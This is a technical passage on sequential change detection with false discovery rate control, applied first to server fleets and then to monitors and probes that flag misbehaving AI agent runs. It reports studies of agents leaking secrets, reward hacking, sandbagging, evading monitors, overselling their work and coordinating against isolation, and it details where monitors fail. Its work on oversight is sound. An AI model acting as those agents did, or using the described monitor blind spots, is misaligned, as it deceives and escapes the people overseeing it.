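The guarantee has several gaps. After an expected ten weeks, the permitted FDR reaches 100%, so the limit has no effect. A team could restart the procedure every week, but each week would then have its own 10% limit, and a healthy fleet could produce about five false reports a year. Like any FDR limit, this one applies only to the average, and the false share in a single report can be much higher. The guarantee also covers only the streams flagged at the moment the operator acts. The system can withdraw a flag when the evidence weakens, so a ticket queue that keeps every past alert contains a different set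 of streams, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Finally, the theory assumes that each stream changes at most once.

### E-values and e-detectors

An e-value averages at most 1 if nothing has changed, like the payout of a one-dollar bet on a change at fair or worse odds. By Markov's inequality, the e-value of an unchanged stream reaches 1/α with probability at most α, so an e-value of 20 is at least as convincing as a p-value of 0.05.

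If the noise is normally distributed and the team is looking for an upward shift of μ standard deviations, one e-value for a measurement X is the likelihood ratio

L = exp(μX − μ²/2).

With μ = 1, an average measurement gives an e-value of 0.61 and a measurement of 3 gives 12. That is much weaker evidence than the one-sided p-value for the same measurement of 3, which is about 1 in 740. Wang and Ramdas (2020) acknowledge in *False discovery rate control with e-values* that p-values often detect more when their assumptions are true. But an e-value requires only a limit on an average, whereas a p-value requires the whole distribution, including its far tail. E-values from successive observations can also be multiplied together, provided each has an expected value of at most 1 given the earlier ones. Wang and Ramdas proved that Benjamini-Hochberg with e-values keeps the FDR within its target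 under any dependence between the tests, without the correction that p-values need.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, extended the idea to changes that can begin at any time. An *e-detector* is a running score that is never negative. If nothing has changed, its expected value whenever the operator stops is at most the expected number of observations so far. One example is the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic from the 1960s, which starts at M₀ = 0 and follows

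Mₜ = (Mₜ₋₁ + 1) × Lₜ.

In terms of betting, the gambler adds a dollar before each observation and bets the whole amount. Each new dollar is a bet that the change begins now, so if the change comes after six months, winnings on the newest dollars don't first have to make up for six months of losses. Replacing Mₜ₋₁ + 1 with the larger of Mₜ₋₁ and 1 gives another e-detector, whose logarithm is essentially a CUSUM.

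If the software raises an alarm when the score reaches b, the average run length is at least b. This is because the score at the alarm is at least b, and its expected value cannot exceed the expected time to the alarm. The team can therefore set the threshold without simulations or a long history.

The factor L can be calculated without a complete model of the data. Shin and colleagues monitored the points difference in each Cleveland Cavaliers basketball game from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that the average had been −1 or lower before any improvement and that no difference exceeded 80 points. With a threshold of 1,000, which guarantees at least 1,000 games on average before a false alarm, the e-detector found an improvement in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

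### Benjamini-Hochberg with e-detectors

Dandapanthula and Ramdas call their main procedure *e-d-BH*. For K streams and a limit of α on error over patience, the software does the following after each observation:

1. Update the e-detector of every stream.
2. Sort the scores from largest to smallest.
3. Compare the rth largest score with K/(αr).
4. Find the largest r for which the score reaches this threshold, and flag the r streams with the highest scores. If no score reaches its threshold, flag none.

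To see why this works, suppose the procedure flags N streams. Each healthy stream among them has a score M of at least K/(αN), so its contribution to the false share, 1/N, is at most αM/K. Summing these contributions and taking expectations shows that the FDR is at most α/K times the total expected score of the healthy streams. There are at most K healthy streams, and each has an expected score no higher than the expected monitoring time, so the FDR is at most α times the expected monitoring time.

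With 10,000 streams and a 10% budget over an expected week of one-minute observations, the threshold is 10,000 × 100,800/r, or about 1 billion/r. After a shift of μ standard deviations, the logarithm of the evidence grows by an average of μ²/2 per observation. At r = 1, a shift of one standard deviation therefore takes about ln(1.008 billion)/0.5 = 41.5 observations to reach the threshold.

| Streams flagged together | Evidence needed in each | Observations for a shift of one standard deviation |
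|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 billion | 41.5 |
| 10 | 100 million | 36.9 |
| 100 | 10 million | 32.3 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 27.6 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 23.0 |

These are times for a typical stream, and the slowest of 100 changed streams takes longer. When the procedure has flagged 50 of these streams, the threshold is 20 million, which a typical stream reaches after about 34 observations.

The estimates agree fairly well with the simulations by Dandapanthula and Ramdas, which used 100 streams, a shift of half a standard deviation and a budget of 5% over 400 observations. When 10 streams changed, the formula gives 92 observations to flag eight of them, and the simulated average was 85. When 50 changed, it gives 79 observations to flag 40, and the average was 77. A version with the Bonferroni threshold, which does not fall as more streams change, took 104 observations in the first case and 112 in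 the second. The paper also proves a bound for any error level, but this bound is much looser. For a single changed stream in the fleet of 10,000, it guarantees only that 89 observations give at least an even chance of detection.

The procedure is designed for lasting changes. If a fault moves one metric by four standard deviations for a single minute, even an e-detector with μ = 4 would need a measurement of about 7.2 standard deviations to reach a billion. An ordinary threshold with the same average run length would be about 6 standard deviations.

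### More streams cost little if the model is right

The required evidence is proportional to the number of streams, but the delay depends only on the logarithm of that number. Monitoring 100,000 streams instead of 10,000 adds 4.6 observations to the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation. A tenfold longer expected duration or a tenfold smaller budget adds the same delay. If the number of changed streams grows in proportion to the fleet, the larger fleet adds almost no delay. The size of the shift matters far more, since a shift a tenth as large takes 100 times as long to detect, about 4,100 minutes or nearly three days.

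Dandapanthula and Ramdas also prove that, for independent streams with normally distributed noise, the shortest possible delay for any procedure with the same limit is about 2·log(1/α)/μ² when α is very small. Both e-d-BH and the Bonferroni version achieve this. Evidence that other streams have changed can lower the threshold for a given stream, but it cannot replace evidence from that stream. The theorem keeps the number of streams fixed as α shrinks, so it does not show which version is better for a very large fleet.

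All of this assumes L has an expected value of at most 1 on a healthy stream. If the standard deviation of the noise is 10% higher than the team believes, the expected value is 1.11 for μ = 1, and the excess compounds with every observation. A stream's score then reaches a billion by chance roughly 35 times as often, according to a standard approximation for CUSUM charts.

Some newer methods require fewer assumptions. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) describes a framework for detecting changes when the team knows neither the pre-change nor the post-change distribution.

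### Ordinary FDR control without a time limit

The same approach can also keep the FDR below a fixed target no matter when the operator acts. By the first result, such a system must have some chance of never raising an alert on a healthy fleet. Dandapanthula and Ramdas achieve this by giving the gambler one dollar in total, divided in advance among all possible starting times. If the share for a change at observation j is 1/(j(j + 1)), bets on later changes start with less money, so detecting those changes takes more evidence.

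For the fleet of 10,000 with a permanent FDR limit of 10%, detecting a one-standard-deviation shift that begins in a single stream after a year takes at most about 76 observations, compared with 41.5 for e-d-BH with its weekly budget. The added delay is moderate for a permanent guarantee. Alpha-death is less of a problem here than for online rules such as LORD, because evidence of a lasting fault accumulates until it crosses the higher threshold. A short fault late in the year would still go unnoticed.

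### Comparison with CUSUM, Bayesian and global methods

In the main comparison by Dandapanthula and Ramdas, the operator acts on each method's first report. The comparison uses 100 streams and 400 observations, with a target of 5%. Either nothing changes, or 50 streams shift by half a standard deviation at observation 101. The last column excludes simulations in which the method reported something before the change.

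| Method | False reports when nothing changes | FDR of the first report, 50 changes | Changed streams in the first report | Observations until the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-d-BH | 2.7% | 0.3% | 2.1 | 29 |
| Bonferroni version | 2.7% | 0.3% | 1.1 | 30 |
| Gandy and Lau, 5% at each time | 91% | 62% | 1.2 | 12 |
| Gandy and Lau, target divided by 400 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 1.8 | 38 |
| MD-FDR (Bayesian) | 2.9% | 0.9% | 2.0 | 27 |
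| Posterior LFDR (Bayesian) | 95% | 69% | 0.4 | 9 |

The two fastest methods are fast because they report changes based on weak evidence, and most of their first reports are false. Among the other four, e-d-BH detects the largest number of changed streams, though only slightly more than MD-FDR, which Chen, Zhang and Poor proposed in 2020.

The Bayesian methods rely on assumptions about when streams will change. In this test, they assumed that half of the streams would never change and that the others would change after 100 observations on average. MD-FDR therefore needs stronger evidence to report a new change as time passes. When the shift came at observation 251 instead of 101, its delay rose from 27 to 33 observations, while that of e-d-BH stayed at 29. Posterior LFDR, which comes from *Optimal Parallel Sequential Change Detection under Generalized Performance Measures* (2022), flags streams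 as long as their average probability of being healthy is at most 5%. On a healthy fleet, its assumption that half the streams will change is badly wrong, which explains the 95%. When the simulated changes followed the assumed probabilities, it reported them after 26 observations, compared with 53 for e-d-BH, and its FDR was 3.8%. A team with reliable records of how often its streams fail could benefit from such a method, but can expect many false reports if the failure rate drops.

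The global methods of Mei, Xie and Siegmund, and Chan detect changes faster than e-d-BH when many streams change, but they don't identify which ones changed. In simulations with 50 streams and an average run length of about 1,000 for every method, the global methods detected a shift of 0.4 standard deviations in 25 streams after 8 to 9 observations, while e-d-BH took 27. When only five streams shifted, the global methods took 34 to 44 observations and e-d-BH took 44. Despite the similar run lengths, Xie and Siegmund's and Chan's methods raised a false alarm within the first 100 observations in about 9% of simulations, compared with 2.6% for e-d-BH.

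### Fleets whose membership changes

The streams in these comparisons stay the same throughout, but in practice servers come and go, and operators take faulty ones out of service. Chen and Li (2019), in *Compound Sequential Change-point Detection in Parallel Data Streams*, studied permanent removal of streams. Their example is a pool of questions for standardised tests, where each question is a stream and a change occurs when the question leaks to future candidates. The testing organisation wants few leaked questions among those still in use, but also to keep good questions because new ones are expensive.

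The method therefore limits the share of changed streams among those that remain, not the share of false alarms among those it removes. It calculates the probability that each question has leaked, then keeps as many of the least likely ones as it can without their average probability exceeding the limit. Suppose the probabilities for five questions are 1%, 2%, 4%, 10% and 60%, and the limit is 5%. The first four average 4.25% and all five average 15.4%, so the method keeps four and retires the fifth. Chen and Li proved that no other method with the same limit keeps more questions in use, if all questions follow the same known distributions and leak independently at the same constant rate.

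Such a limit has to be very low when faults are rare. If ten of 10,000 servers are faulty, only 0.1% of the fleet has changed, so with a limit of 5% the method could leave all ten in service even if there were no doubt which ten they were.

*Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (Lee, Chen and Li, 2025) allows streams to join as well as leave. Its method, SHEREF, divides each stream's Shiryaev–Roberts score by the time t since monitoring began, then applies Benjamini-Hochberg. The threshold for the original score is therefore Kt/(αr), where α is now the FDR target at each fixed time and K is the largest number of streams that can be active at once. The total number of streams that ever pass through the fleet does not matter, because each healthy stream adds at most 1 to the total expected score per observation while it is active. With at most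 K streams active at a time, that total is at most Kt after t observations, however often the membership changes.

The choice of active streams can depend on past data and past alerts, but not on measurements that have yet to arrive. A fleet would violate this condition if servers crashed and dropped out of the data just before they would have reported a very high load. The method also requires knowing the distributions before and after the change.

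Lee and colleagues tested SHEREF with 100 active streams, replacing each flagged stream with a new one. The basic version was very cautious, with an FDR that never rose above 1.3% against a target of 10%. Of the streams it left unflagged, 21% had already changed, compared with 35% and 53% for two older methods. A version that assumes independence over time and only positive dependence between streams had an FDR of up to 8.1% and reduced the share of unflagged streams that had already changed to 11%.

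The guarantee again applies only at fixed times. Dandapanthula and Ramdas ran SHEREF on a fixed set of 100 healthy streams with a target FDR of 5%. The FDR was 0.15% at observation 400, but 5.9% for an operator who acted on the first alert. In return, when streams did change, SHEREF identified 80% of them about eight observations sooner than e-d-BH.

### What dependence the guarantee tolerates

The proof for e-d-BH only adds up expected values, so the noise in different streams can depend on each other in any way within a given minute. But the next factor L of a healthy stream must have an expected value of at most 1 given everything the operator has already seen in all the streams, not just that one.

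Dandapanthula and Ramdas give an extreme example in which one stream always shows the next value of another. Each stream looks like pure noise by itself, but an operator who watches both knows one stream's next value in advance and can use it to decide when to stop. A milder form is common in data centres, where a surge at the load balancer may reach the servers a minute later. After such a surge, a healthy server's L has an expected value above 1. The team can restore the guarantee by predicting each server's load from the balancer's traffic and testing only the difference between the actual and predicted load.

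In *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure*, Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) describe a condition under which evidence calculated separately for each stream stays valid for the whole fleet. Each minute's measurements must depend on the past only through factors the software has recorded, such as current traffic. An unrecorded influence that lasts for hours, such as a slow database, violates this condition because measurements from the first few minutes help predict later ones. It would therefore damage the guarantee more than strong correlations between streams that don't carry over from one minute to the next.

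When Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated 100 streams with heavy-tailed noise and a correlation of 0.5, the FDR stayed well below 5%. They scored each stream using only whether each measurement fell above or below its usual centre. A value above the centre multiplied the score by 1.5, and a value below it multiplied the score by 0.5. The average factor is 1 for any noise that is symmetric around the centre, however heavy its tails. But ignoring the size of each measurement slows detection. In the fleet of 10,000 streams, a single stream with normally distributed noise and a shift of one standard deviation would need about 90 observations to reach a score of a billion, instead of 41.5. Even an enormous fault would need 52, because no measurement can raise the score by more than half.

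## Monitors that read AI agents' runs, and how their errors multiply

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, such as a file editor or a web browser. A *run* is one complete task, including all its steps. Companies want to detect runs in which an agent misbehaves, for example by disclosing a password or faking a test result. A monitor can gather evidence of a fault from a server's error rate for days, but a run soon ends and another begins. The number of tests therefore grows with the number of tasks people give agents and the number of steps in each task.

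### How a monitor scores a run

A *monitor* is a program or model that scores an agent's steps or runs and flags those that reach a threshold. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a monitor by what it reads, how often it gives a score and how it calculates the score. It may read only the agent's latest message or the whole run so far. In the paper's tests, a language model rates how suspicious a message is from 1 to 10, and the software averages several such ratings. The monitor flags the run at the first score that reaches the threshold, and the software can then block the run or ask a person to review it.

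Some monitors score a finished run as a whole. *RH-Detect* (2026) prompts a language model to give its reasoning and then a probability, from 0 to 100, that the user would want the run flagged as a *reward hack*. A reward hack is a run in which the agent earned a high score in a way the task's author did not intend, such as by editing the tests. A *probe* is a classifier much smaller than a language model that uses the agent's *activations*, the numbers its neural network computes while producing an output.

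A team has to measure the false positive rate on harmless runs, because none of these scores is a p-value. A score of 95 does not mean that only 5% of harmless runs would score that high.

### From a step to a run

False positives accumulate across the steps of a run as they do across a fleet's metrics. If a monitor scores n steps of a harmless run independently, each with a false positive rate of p, the chance of at least one flag is again 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a 5% rate becomes 22.6% with 5 chances for a flag, 40.1% with 10 and 64.2% with 20. If the steps' errors aren't independent, the run's false positive rate can be anywhere from p to np.

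| False positive rate per step | Harmless runs flagged, 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 99.4% | Practically all |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.02% | 0.1% | 1% |

An alarm threshold that works for short tasks can become useless when agents take on longer ones, even if the monitor judges each step as accurately as before.

### From a run to a fleet

Suppose a company's agents complete five million runs a day and misbehave in one of every 100,000. The monitor flags 90% of misbehaving runs and 0.1% of harmless ones. Each day, it flags 45 of the 50 misbehaving runs and about 5,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each flag, the company needs more than 100 full-time reviewers to find those 45 runs.

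For half of its flags to be true while it still detects 90% of misbehaving runs, the monitor could raise only 45 false flags a day. That is a false positive rate of 9 in a million, 111 times lower than before. Raising the same monitor's threshold would not achieve this, because it would also miss more misbehaviour. If the scores of harmless and misbehaving runs follow two bell curves of equal width, raising the threshold until half of the flags are true would leave the monitor catching only about 24 of the 50 misbehaving runs, with about 24 false flags.

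The team also has to confirm such a low rate. If the true rate were α or higher, m independent harmless runs would all pass without a flag with probability at most (1 − α)ᵐ. To rule this out with 95% confidence, that probability must be no more than 5%, which gives the minimum that Gao uses:

m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α).

To show that the monitor's false-flag rate is below 5%, the team needs 59 harmless runs with no flags. To show that it is below 9 in a million, the team needs about 333,000, again with no flags. A monitor with a true rate of exactly 9 in a million would raise three false flags on average in that many runs, and would raise none only one time in twenty. If the team sees three false flags, it needs about 860,000 runs in total to reach the same conclusion.

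A fleet of five million runs a day produces 333,000 runs in about an hour and a half. The team can fix the threshold, let the monitor score live runs and investigate only the flagged ones, because only a flagged run can be a false alarm. But the runs have to be independent, so a thousand attempts at one task provide much less evidence than a thousand different tasks. In one of Gao's experiments, the test set contained 2,237 scored steps, but there were only 23 independent harmless tasks for setting the threshold. Confirming a false alarm rate of even 10% takes 29 such tasks, so Gao's procedure did not set a threshold.

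### Why coarse scores set a minimum

If a monitor rates runs in whole numbers from 1 to 10, its strictest threshold is 10. Suppose 0.1% of harmless runs and 90% of misbehaving runs get a 10. The false positive rate then can't go below 0.1% unless the monitor flags nothing. The team is left with 45 true flags and 5,000 false ones, which no threshold can separate. Reviewing a random tenth of these runs would reduce the work, but it would find only about a tenth of the misbehaving ones and leave precision unchanged.

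Averaging several ratings makes the scale finer. Five ratings from 1 to 10 have 46 possible averages, up from 10 values for a single rating. Averaging lowers the minimum false alarm rate only if the ratings of harmless runs vary, because a harmless run rated 10 every time still averages 10. A scale from 0 to 100 has the same problem if many harmless runs score 100.

Tied scores also complicate calibration. Gao takes the threshold from the scores of harmless runs and flags a new run only if its score is strictly higher. The error guarantee then holds for rounded scores too. But if the threshold is the highest score on the scale, the monitor can never flag a run.

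### Agents under pressure to reveal a secret

Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, measured errors per step and per run in the same experiment. In the experiment, one agent does routine work and has access to a secret, such as a password for releasing software, that its operator has told it never to share. A second agent keeps asking for the secret for up to 20 rounds. The first agent often refuses for a while and then gives in.

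Each step is a *call*, a single request to the model that ends in a reply or a tool call. A probe scores each call from the model's activations before the model writes anything. Raghav set the threshold so that the probe flagged 5% of calls in control runs, in which nobody asked for the secret.

In 89 new runs with the model Qwen3-32B, the agent leaked the secret in 38 and refused throughout in 51. The probe flagged 31 of the 38 leaking calls (82%) and 5.5% of the calls in runs without a leak. Only 24% of the flagged calls were real leaks, because leaks made up about 2% of the 1,825 scored calls. By Bayes' rule, if leaks had made up one in 1,000 calls, only about 1.5% of the flagged calls would have been real leaks at the same flag rates.

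Runs without a leak had a median of 23 scored calls. If errors were independent at 5% per call, 69% of these runs would have had at least one flag. The actual share was 59%, because flags tended to occur in the same runs. This clustering helped only a little, since about 17 independent calls would also produce 59%. Differences in run length may also explain part of the gap, because the 69% assumes that every run has 23 calls.

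If a flag only sends one call to a reviewer, the reviewer's workload depends on the rate of flags per call. If a flag stops the agent, the company would interrupt well over half of the runs in which the agent did nothing wrong.

Some false alarms had a cause other than chance. When Raghav changed the rule in some new runs to let the agent share the value, the probe still flagged at least 97% of disclosures made right after the agent read the value. The probe mostly detects upcoming disclosures, whether or not they are forbidden. As with Meta's cost shifts, a stricter threshold would not remove these false alarms.

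### AI auditors and labelled runs

In October 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published MALT, a collection of 10,919 runs by 21 models on software and research tasks (METR, 2025). People reviewed 2,690 of the runs and found 1,014 harmless and 1,676 with a behaviour of interest, such as reward hacking or *sandbagging* (deliberately underperforming). METR asked language models to classify the reviewed runs. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best of these models caught 80% to 90% of the misbehaviour.

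Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated these tests a year later with two of the original models and three newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. They kept METR's prompt almost unchanged so the results would be comparable, and added a second dataset of risky behaviour by agents working for real users. One reason for the study was METR's investigation of the agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. METR relied on AI to read them, at a cost of roughly $400,000, but wasn't sure how far to trust the results.

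At a false positive rate of 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. News coverage in November reported that about 98% of reward hacks were caught, with some 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. At that false positive rate, the ratio would mean that about one run in 30 was a reward hack. In the fleet where one run in 100,000 involves misbehaviour, the same auditor would raise about 5,100 false alarms for every real catch.

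Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are not yet suitable where a company must catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common a behaviour is. An estimate does not require knowing which flags are true. If the monitor flags a share f of all runs, the base rate is

π = (f − α) / (d − α),

where d is the detection rate and α the false positive rate. With d at 90%, α at 5% and 6.7% of runs flagged, π is 2%.

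The estimate depends heavily on the false positive rate, α. If α is really 4%, the same flags imply a base rate of 3.1%, and if it is 6%, they imply 0.8%. The method works for common behaviours but hardly at all for very rare ones. If one run in 100,000 involves misbehaviour, the true flags add only 9 in a million to f, so the team would have to know α more precisely than that.

### Why precision does not carry over from a benchmark

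A benchmark needs many examples of misbehaviour to measure detection, so its base rate is far higher than in normal use. METR warns that the frequency of labels in MALT does not show how often agents misbehave. Pramod and colleagues avoid the F1 score, a common measure that combines precision and detection, because it changes with the share of harmful runs. They report detection at a false positive rate below 10% instead. This makes monitors easier to compare, but a 10% rate would produce 500,000 false flags a day in the fleet of five million runs.

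Base rates also differ between groups of real users. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used language models to judge 8,600 coding sessions from a public collection and from Zhang's own research group, Transluce. The behaviours included *monitor evasion*, in which an agent weakens the review of its work without permission, and *overselling*, in which it makes its work look more complete or certain than it is. Severe cases of monitor evasion made up 1.9% of the public sessions and 0.0% of Transluce's, while severe cases of overselling made up 1.8% and 0.1%.

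The table shows what the same monitor's flags would be worth in each setting, if it always caught 90% of misbehaviour:

| Runs | Base rate | Precision at a 5% false positive rate | Precision at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed runs in MALT | 62% | 97% | 99.9% |
| Public coding sessions, monitor evasion | 1.9% | 26% | 95% |
| Transluce's sessions, overselling | 0.1% | 1.8% | 47% |
| The fleet of five million runs a day | 0.001% | 0.02% | 0.9% |

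The rates from Zhang's study are themselves based on sessions that a model flagged. Zhang refined the instructions to avoid false positives among severe cases, but 0.1% of about 3,600 sessions is only about four, and the model could have flagged all of them by mistake.

The table keeps detection at 90%, but detection can also be lower outside the benchmark. METR notes that MALT has few natural examples, and that many of the examples it produced by instructing the model to misbehave are obvious. Assuming 90% detection at a false positive rate of 0.1% is already generous. Under the bell-curve model, a monitor that catches 90% at a false positive rate of 5% would catch about 43% at 0.1% and about 9% at 9 in a million.

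A monitor's false positive rate can also change from one set of tasks to another. Gao calibrated monitors on one set of tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents encounter malicious instructions, and tested them on another. Thresholds meant to give a false positive rate of 10% gave rates between 18.7% and 20.0%. The lower figure represents 14 false alarms in 75 harmless cases. If the two sets had been alike, the probability of that many false alarms would have been about 0.2%, even allowing for the limited data used to set the threshold, so the sets probably differed.

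One of Gao's monitors failed in this way even though it would score a randomly chosen unsafe attempt above a randomly chosen safe one 92% of the time. At a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt.

METR also has too few reviewed harmless runs to confirm a very low rate of false flags. If a monitor flagged none of the 1,014 runs, the team could be 95% confident only that the rate was below 0.3%, which would still permit almost 15,000 false flags a day. METR presumes that another 8,229 runs are harmless, but it estimates that 6% of those labels are wrong, so people would have to check every flag raised on them.

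### Calibrating one threshold for the whole run

A team can calibrate a monitor on whole runs instead of working out a run's false alarm rate from the rate at each step. It collects harmless runs, takes the most suspicious score from each and uses these maximum scores to set the threshold. This works however the steps within a run depend on each other, because each run contributes only one number.

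Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested two versions of this method. The first is a form of conformal calibration. With n harmless runs and a target of ε, it chooses the loosest threshold at which the number of flagged runs, k, satisfies

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε.

With 999 harmless runs and a target of 1%, the first version allows the threshold to flag at most nine of them. A new harmless run then has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a flag, averaged over all the sets of runs the team might have collected. The second version keeps that chance below the target for, say, 95% of such sets, so it needs a stricter threshold. At a target of 9 in a million, the first version needs at least 111,000 harmless runs and the second needs about 333,000.

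Both require new runs to resemble the old ones, including in length. If runs become twice as long and the added steps are like the others, the false positive rate can nearly double. Schirmer and colleagues note that a single threshold does not adjust if scores tend to change as a run proceeds.

Limiting false alarms per run can mean missing many leaks. With a threshold that flagged about 5% of runs without a leak, Raghav's probe caught only 10 of 38 leaking runs. Even that result is somewhat optimistic, because Raghav chose the threshold on the test runs to illustrate the trade-off. A threshold set on the probe's training runs flagged 29% of new runs without a leak instead of about 5%, presumably because the probe had adapted to the training runs and gave their harmless calls unusually low scores. Calibration therefore requires harmless runs that were not used in training.

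### Adding up evidence during a run

Sequential tests combine the scores from successive steps, as a CUSUM does. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka et al., 2025) estimates how scores are distributed at each step and uses these estimates to update a running e-value. If the estimates are right, the chance that a harmless run's e-value ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however many steps the run has.

A low error rate then delays detection relatively little, provided that the misbehaviour leaves evidence in many steps. If each step of a misbehaving run doubled the evidence, the test would need 10 steps at a false positive rate of 0.1% and 17 at 9 in a million. But agents can reveal a secret in a single call. When Raghav tested whether a probe could predict a leak one call ahead, it did much worse than on the leaking call itself, so the earlier steps contribute little to the total evidence.

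Schirmer and colleagues compared two versions of E-valuator with their single thresholds. In one experiment, language models solved math problems step by step, another model scored each step, and the methods had to detect wrong solutions. The methods kept false alarms within their targets, except that one version of E-valuator exceeded the 5% and 10% targets with one of the models. E-valuator tended to detect more wrong solutions, but much later than the single thresholds, which raised flags about halfway through. One version of E-valuator detected the most in conversations where people tried to provoke harmful answers, but the single thresholds detected the most in another dataset of harmful answers.

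A single threshold is thus competitive with E-valuator and much simpler, since it does not require estimating a separate distribution for every step. But the target false-alarm rates in these tests were several percent or more, so the tests provide little evidence about rates of a few in a million. At such low rates, E-valuator would depend on its estimates of how often harmless runs get extremely high scores.

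*Trains but Doesn't Learn* (Ding and Zhan, 2026) applies a sequential test to AI training runs, which can appear healthy even when the model learns nothing useful. Every ten steps, the detector compares the model's error on the training data with its error on a small set of clean examples. The test limits the chance of any false alarm in a training run to 5%. The detector raised no false alarms in 36 healthy runs and caught 11 of 12 runs with severely corrupted data, typically at step 250 of 300. It caught none of the 11 runs with subtler errors. The 36 healthy runs could only show that the false alarm rate was below 8%, so the 5% limit comes from the mathematics of the test.

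### Sorting the flags afterwards

A team can also reduce the work of reviewing a monitor's flags without changing the monitor. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) examined 510 alarms from several monitors on two benchmarks. Between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms were on safe runs, depending on the monitor and dataset. True and false alarms often had similar scores, so raising the threshold would not have separated them.

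Yan and colleagues therefore trained a program to put likely false alarms at the top of the review queue. It learns from a few runs that people have confirmed as safe and a larger number of unlabeled alarms. Training is difficult because the monitor did not flag the confirmed safe runs, while the program has to find safe runs among the flagged ones. If it treated every alarm as unsafe during training, it would only learn to repeat the monitor's mistakes.

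The method deals with this in three steps:

1. It shifts the confirmed safe examples towards the boundary between flagged and unflagged runs, and it reduces the penalty for ranking an alarm as safe if the alarm is plausibly false.
2. It trains several rankings, takes each alarm's median position and trains a final program to reproduce the order.
3. It adjusts the order using similarities between tasks and between alarms.

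If reviewers checked only the first 5% of the queue, they would find 33.3% more false alarms than with the best existing method. But 5% of 510 alarms is about 25, so the difference can hardly be more than six or seven alarms. The method's average precision, a measure of ranking quality over the whole queue, was 0.64, while a random order would score between 0.39 and 0.58, depending on the monitor.

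The method suits a queue in which about half the flags are false. In the fleet of five million runs, 99% of the flags are false, and the difficulty is finding the 45 true ones. A second check that removed 99% of the false flags and kept 90% of the true ones would leave about 50 false and 40 true, provided its errors were unrelated to the monitor's.

Raghav's results show why that condition matters. With the same limit on flagged runs, the probe alone caught 10 of the 38 leaking runs, and requiring a text-based detector to agree with it caught at most 9. Both detectors used the same input, and at such strict thresholds the text-based one missed most leaks. Raghav recommends passing flags to a reviewer with different information, such as one who can check the agent's drafted reply before it takes effect.

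### A guarantee per run in a growing fleet

Per-run thresholds and sequential tests limit the chance of a false flag in each harmless run. The expected number of false flags in the fleet is still that chance multiplied by the number of harmless runs, whether or not the runs are independent. A 5% limit per run allows about 250,000 false flags a day across five million daily runs, and about 500,000 if the number of runs doubles. Doubling the runs also doubles the reviewers' work, though precision stays the same if the base rate does, because true flags double too.

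To keep the number of false flags constant as the fleet grows, the team has to lower the false positive rate per run. If the fleet produces five million runs a day, a limit of one false flag a day requires a rate of 2 in 10 million. Confirming that rate takes about 15 million harmless runs without a flag, or three days of the fleet's output. A fleet ten times as large would need ten times as many runs, which it would also produce in three days, but its monitor would need a higher threshold. If the monitor that caught 90% of misbehaviour at a false positive rate of 0.1% follows the bell-curve model, it would catch about 24% in the smaller fleet and 13% in the larger one.

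## Detecting changes shared by many AI agents

A limit on false flags per run treats each run as a separate test. But the agents in a fleet often run the same model with the same instructions, and a single *judge*, a language model that grades their work, may score them all. An update to a shared model changes every agent at once, whereas one server's failure usually leaves the others working. If the judge changes, thousands of healthy agents can appear to get worse together. Agents can also influence one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate communicated with one another and coordinated their actions.

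### Three updates to a coding agent

In spring 2026, the AI company Anthropic had trouble detecting changes shared by many of its agents. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three updates that made its coding agent worse. On March 4, the company reduced the default amount of reasoning. On March 26, it released an update meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug caused the software to keep deleting reasoning on every later turn, which made the agent forgetful. On April 16, the company instructed the agent to write less.

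Anthropic at first found users' complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems. Each update affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop, and removed the instruction four days after its release.

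### How much the average of 10,000 agents can show

Suppose each agent attempts 20 tasks a day and completes 80% of them on average. If the tasks are independent, an agent's daily success rate has a standard deviation of 8.9 percentage points. An update that lowers the average to 77% causes a drop of a third of a standard deviation for one agent, which is far too small to flag. The average of 10,000 independent agents has a standard deviation of 0.09 points, so the same 3-point drop is 34 standard deviations.

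This gain depends on the agents being independent. If every pair of N agents has a correlation of ρ, then

variance of the average = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

As N grows, the second term approaches zero and the variance approaches ρσ². The average of N correlated agents varies as much as the average of N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, a number that never exceeds 1/ρ.

| Correlation between agents | Equivalent number of independent agents | Standard deviation of the average, in points | Size of a 3-point fall, in standard deviations |
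|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.09 | 34 |
| 0.001 | 909 | 0.30 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.90 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 5.7 | 0.5 |

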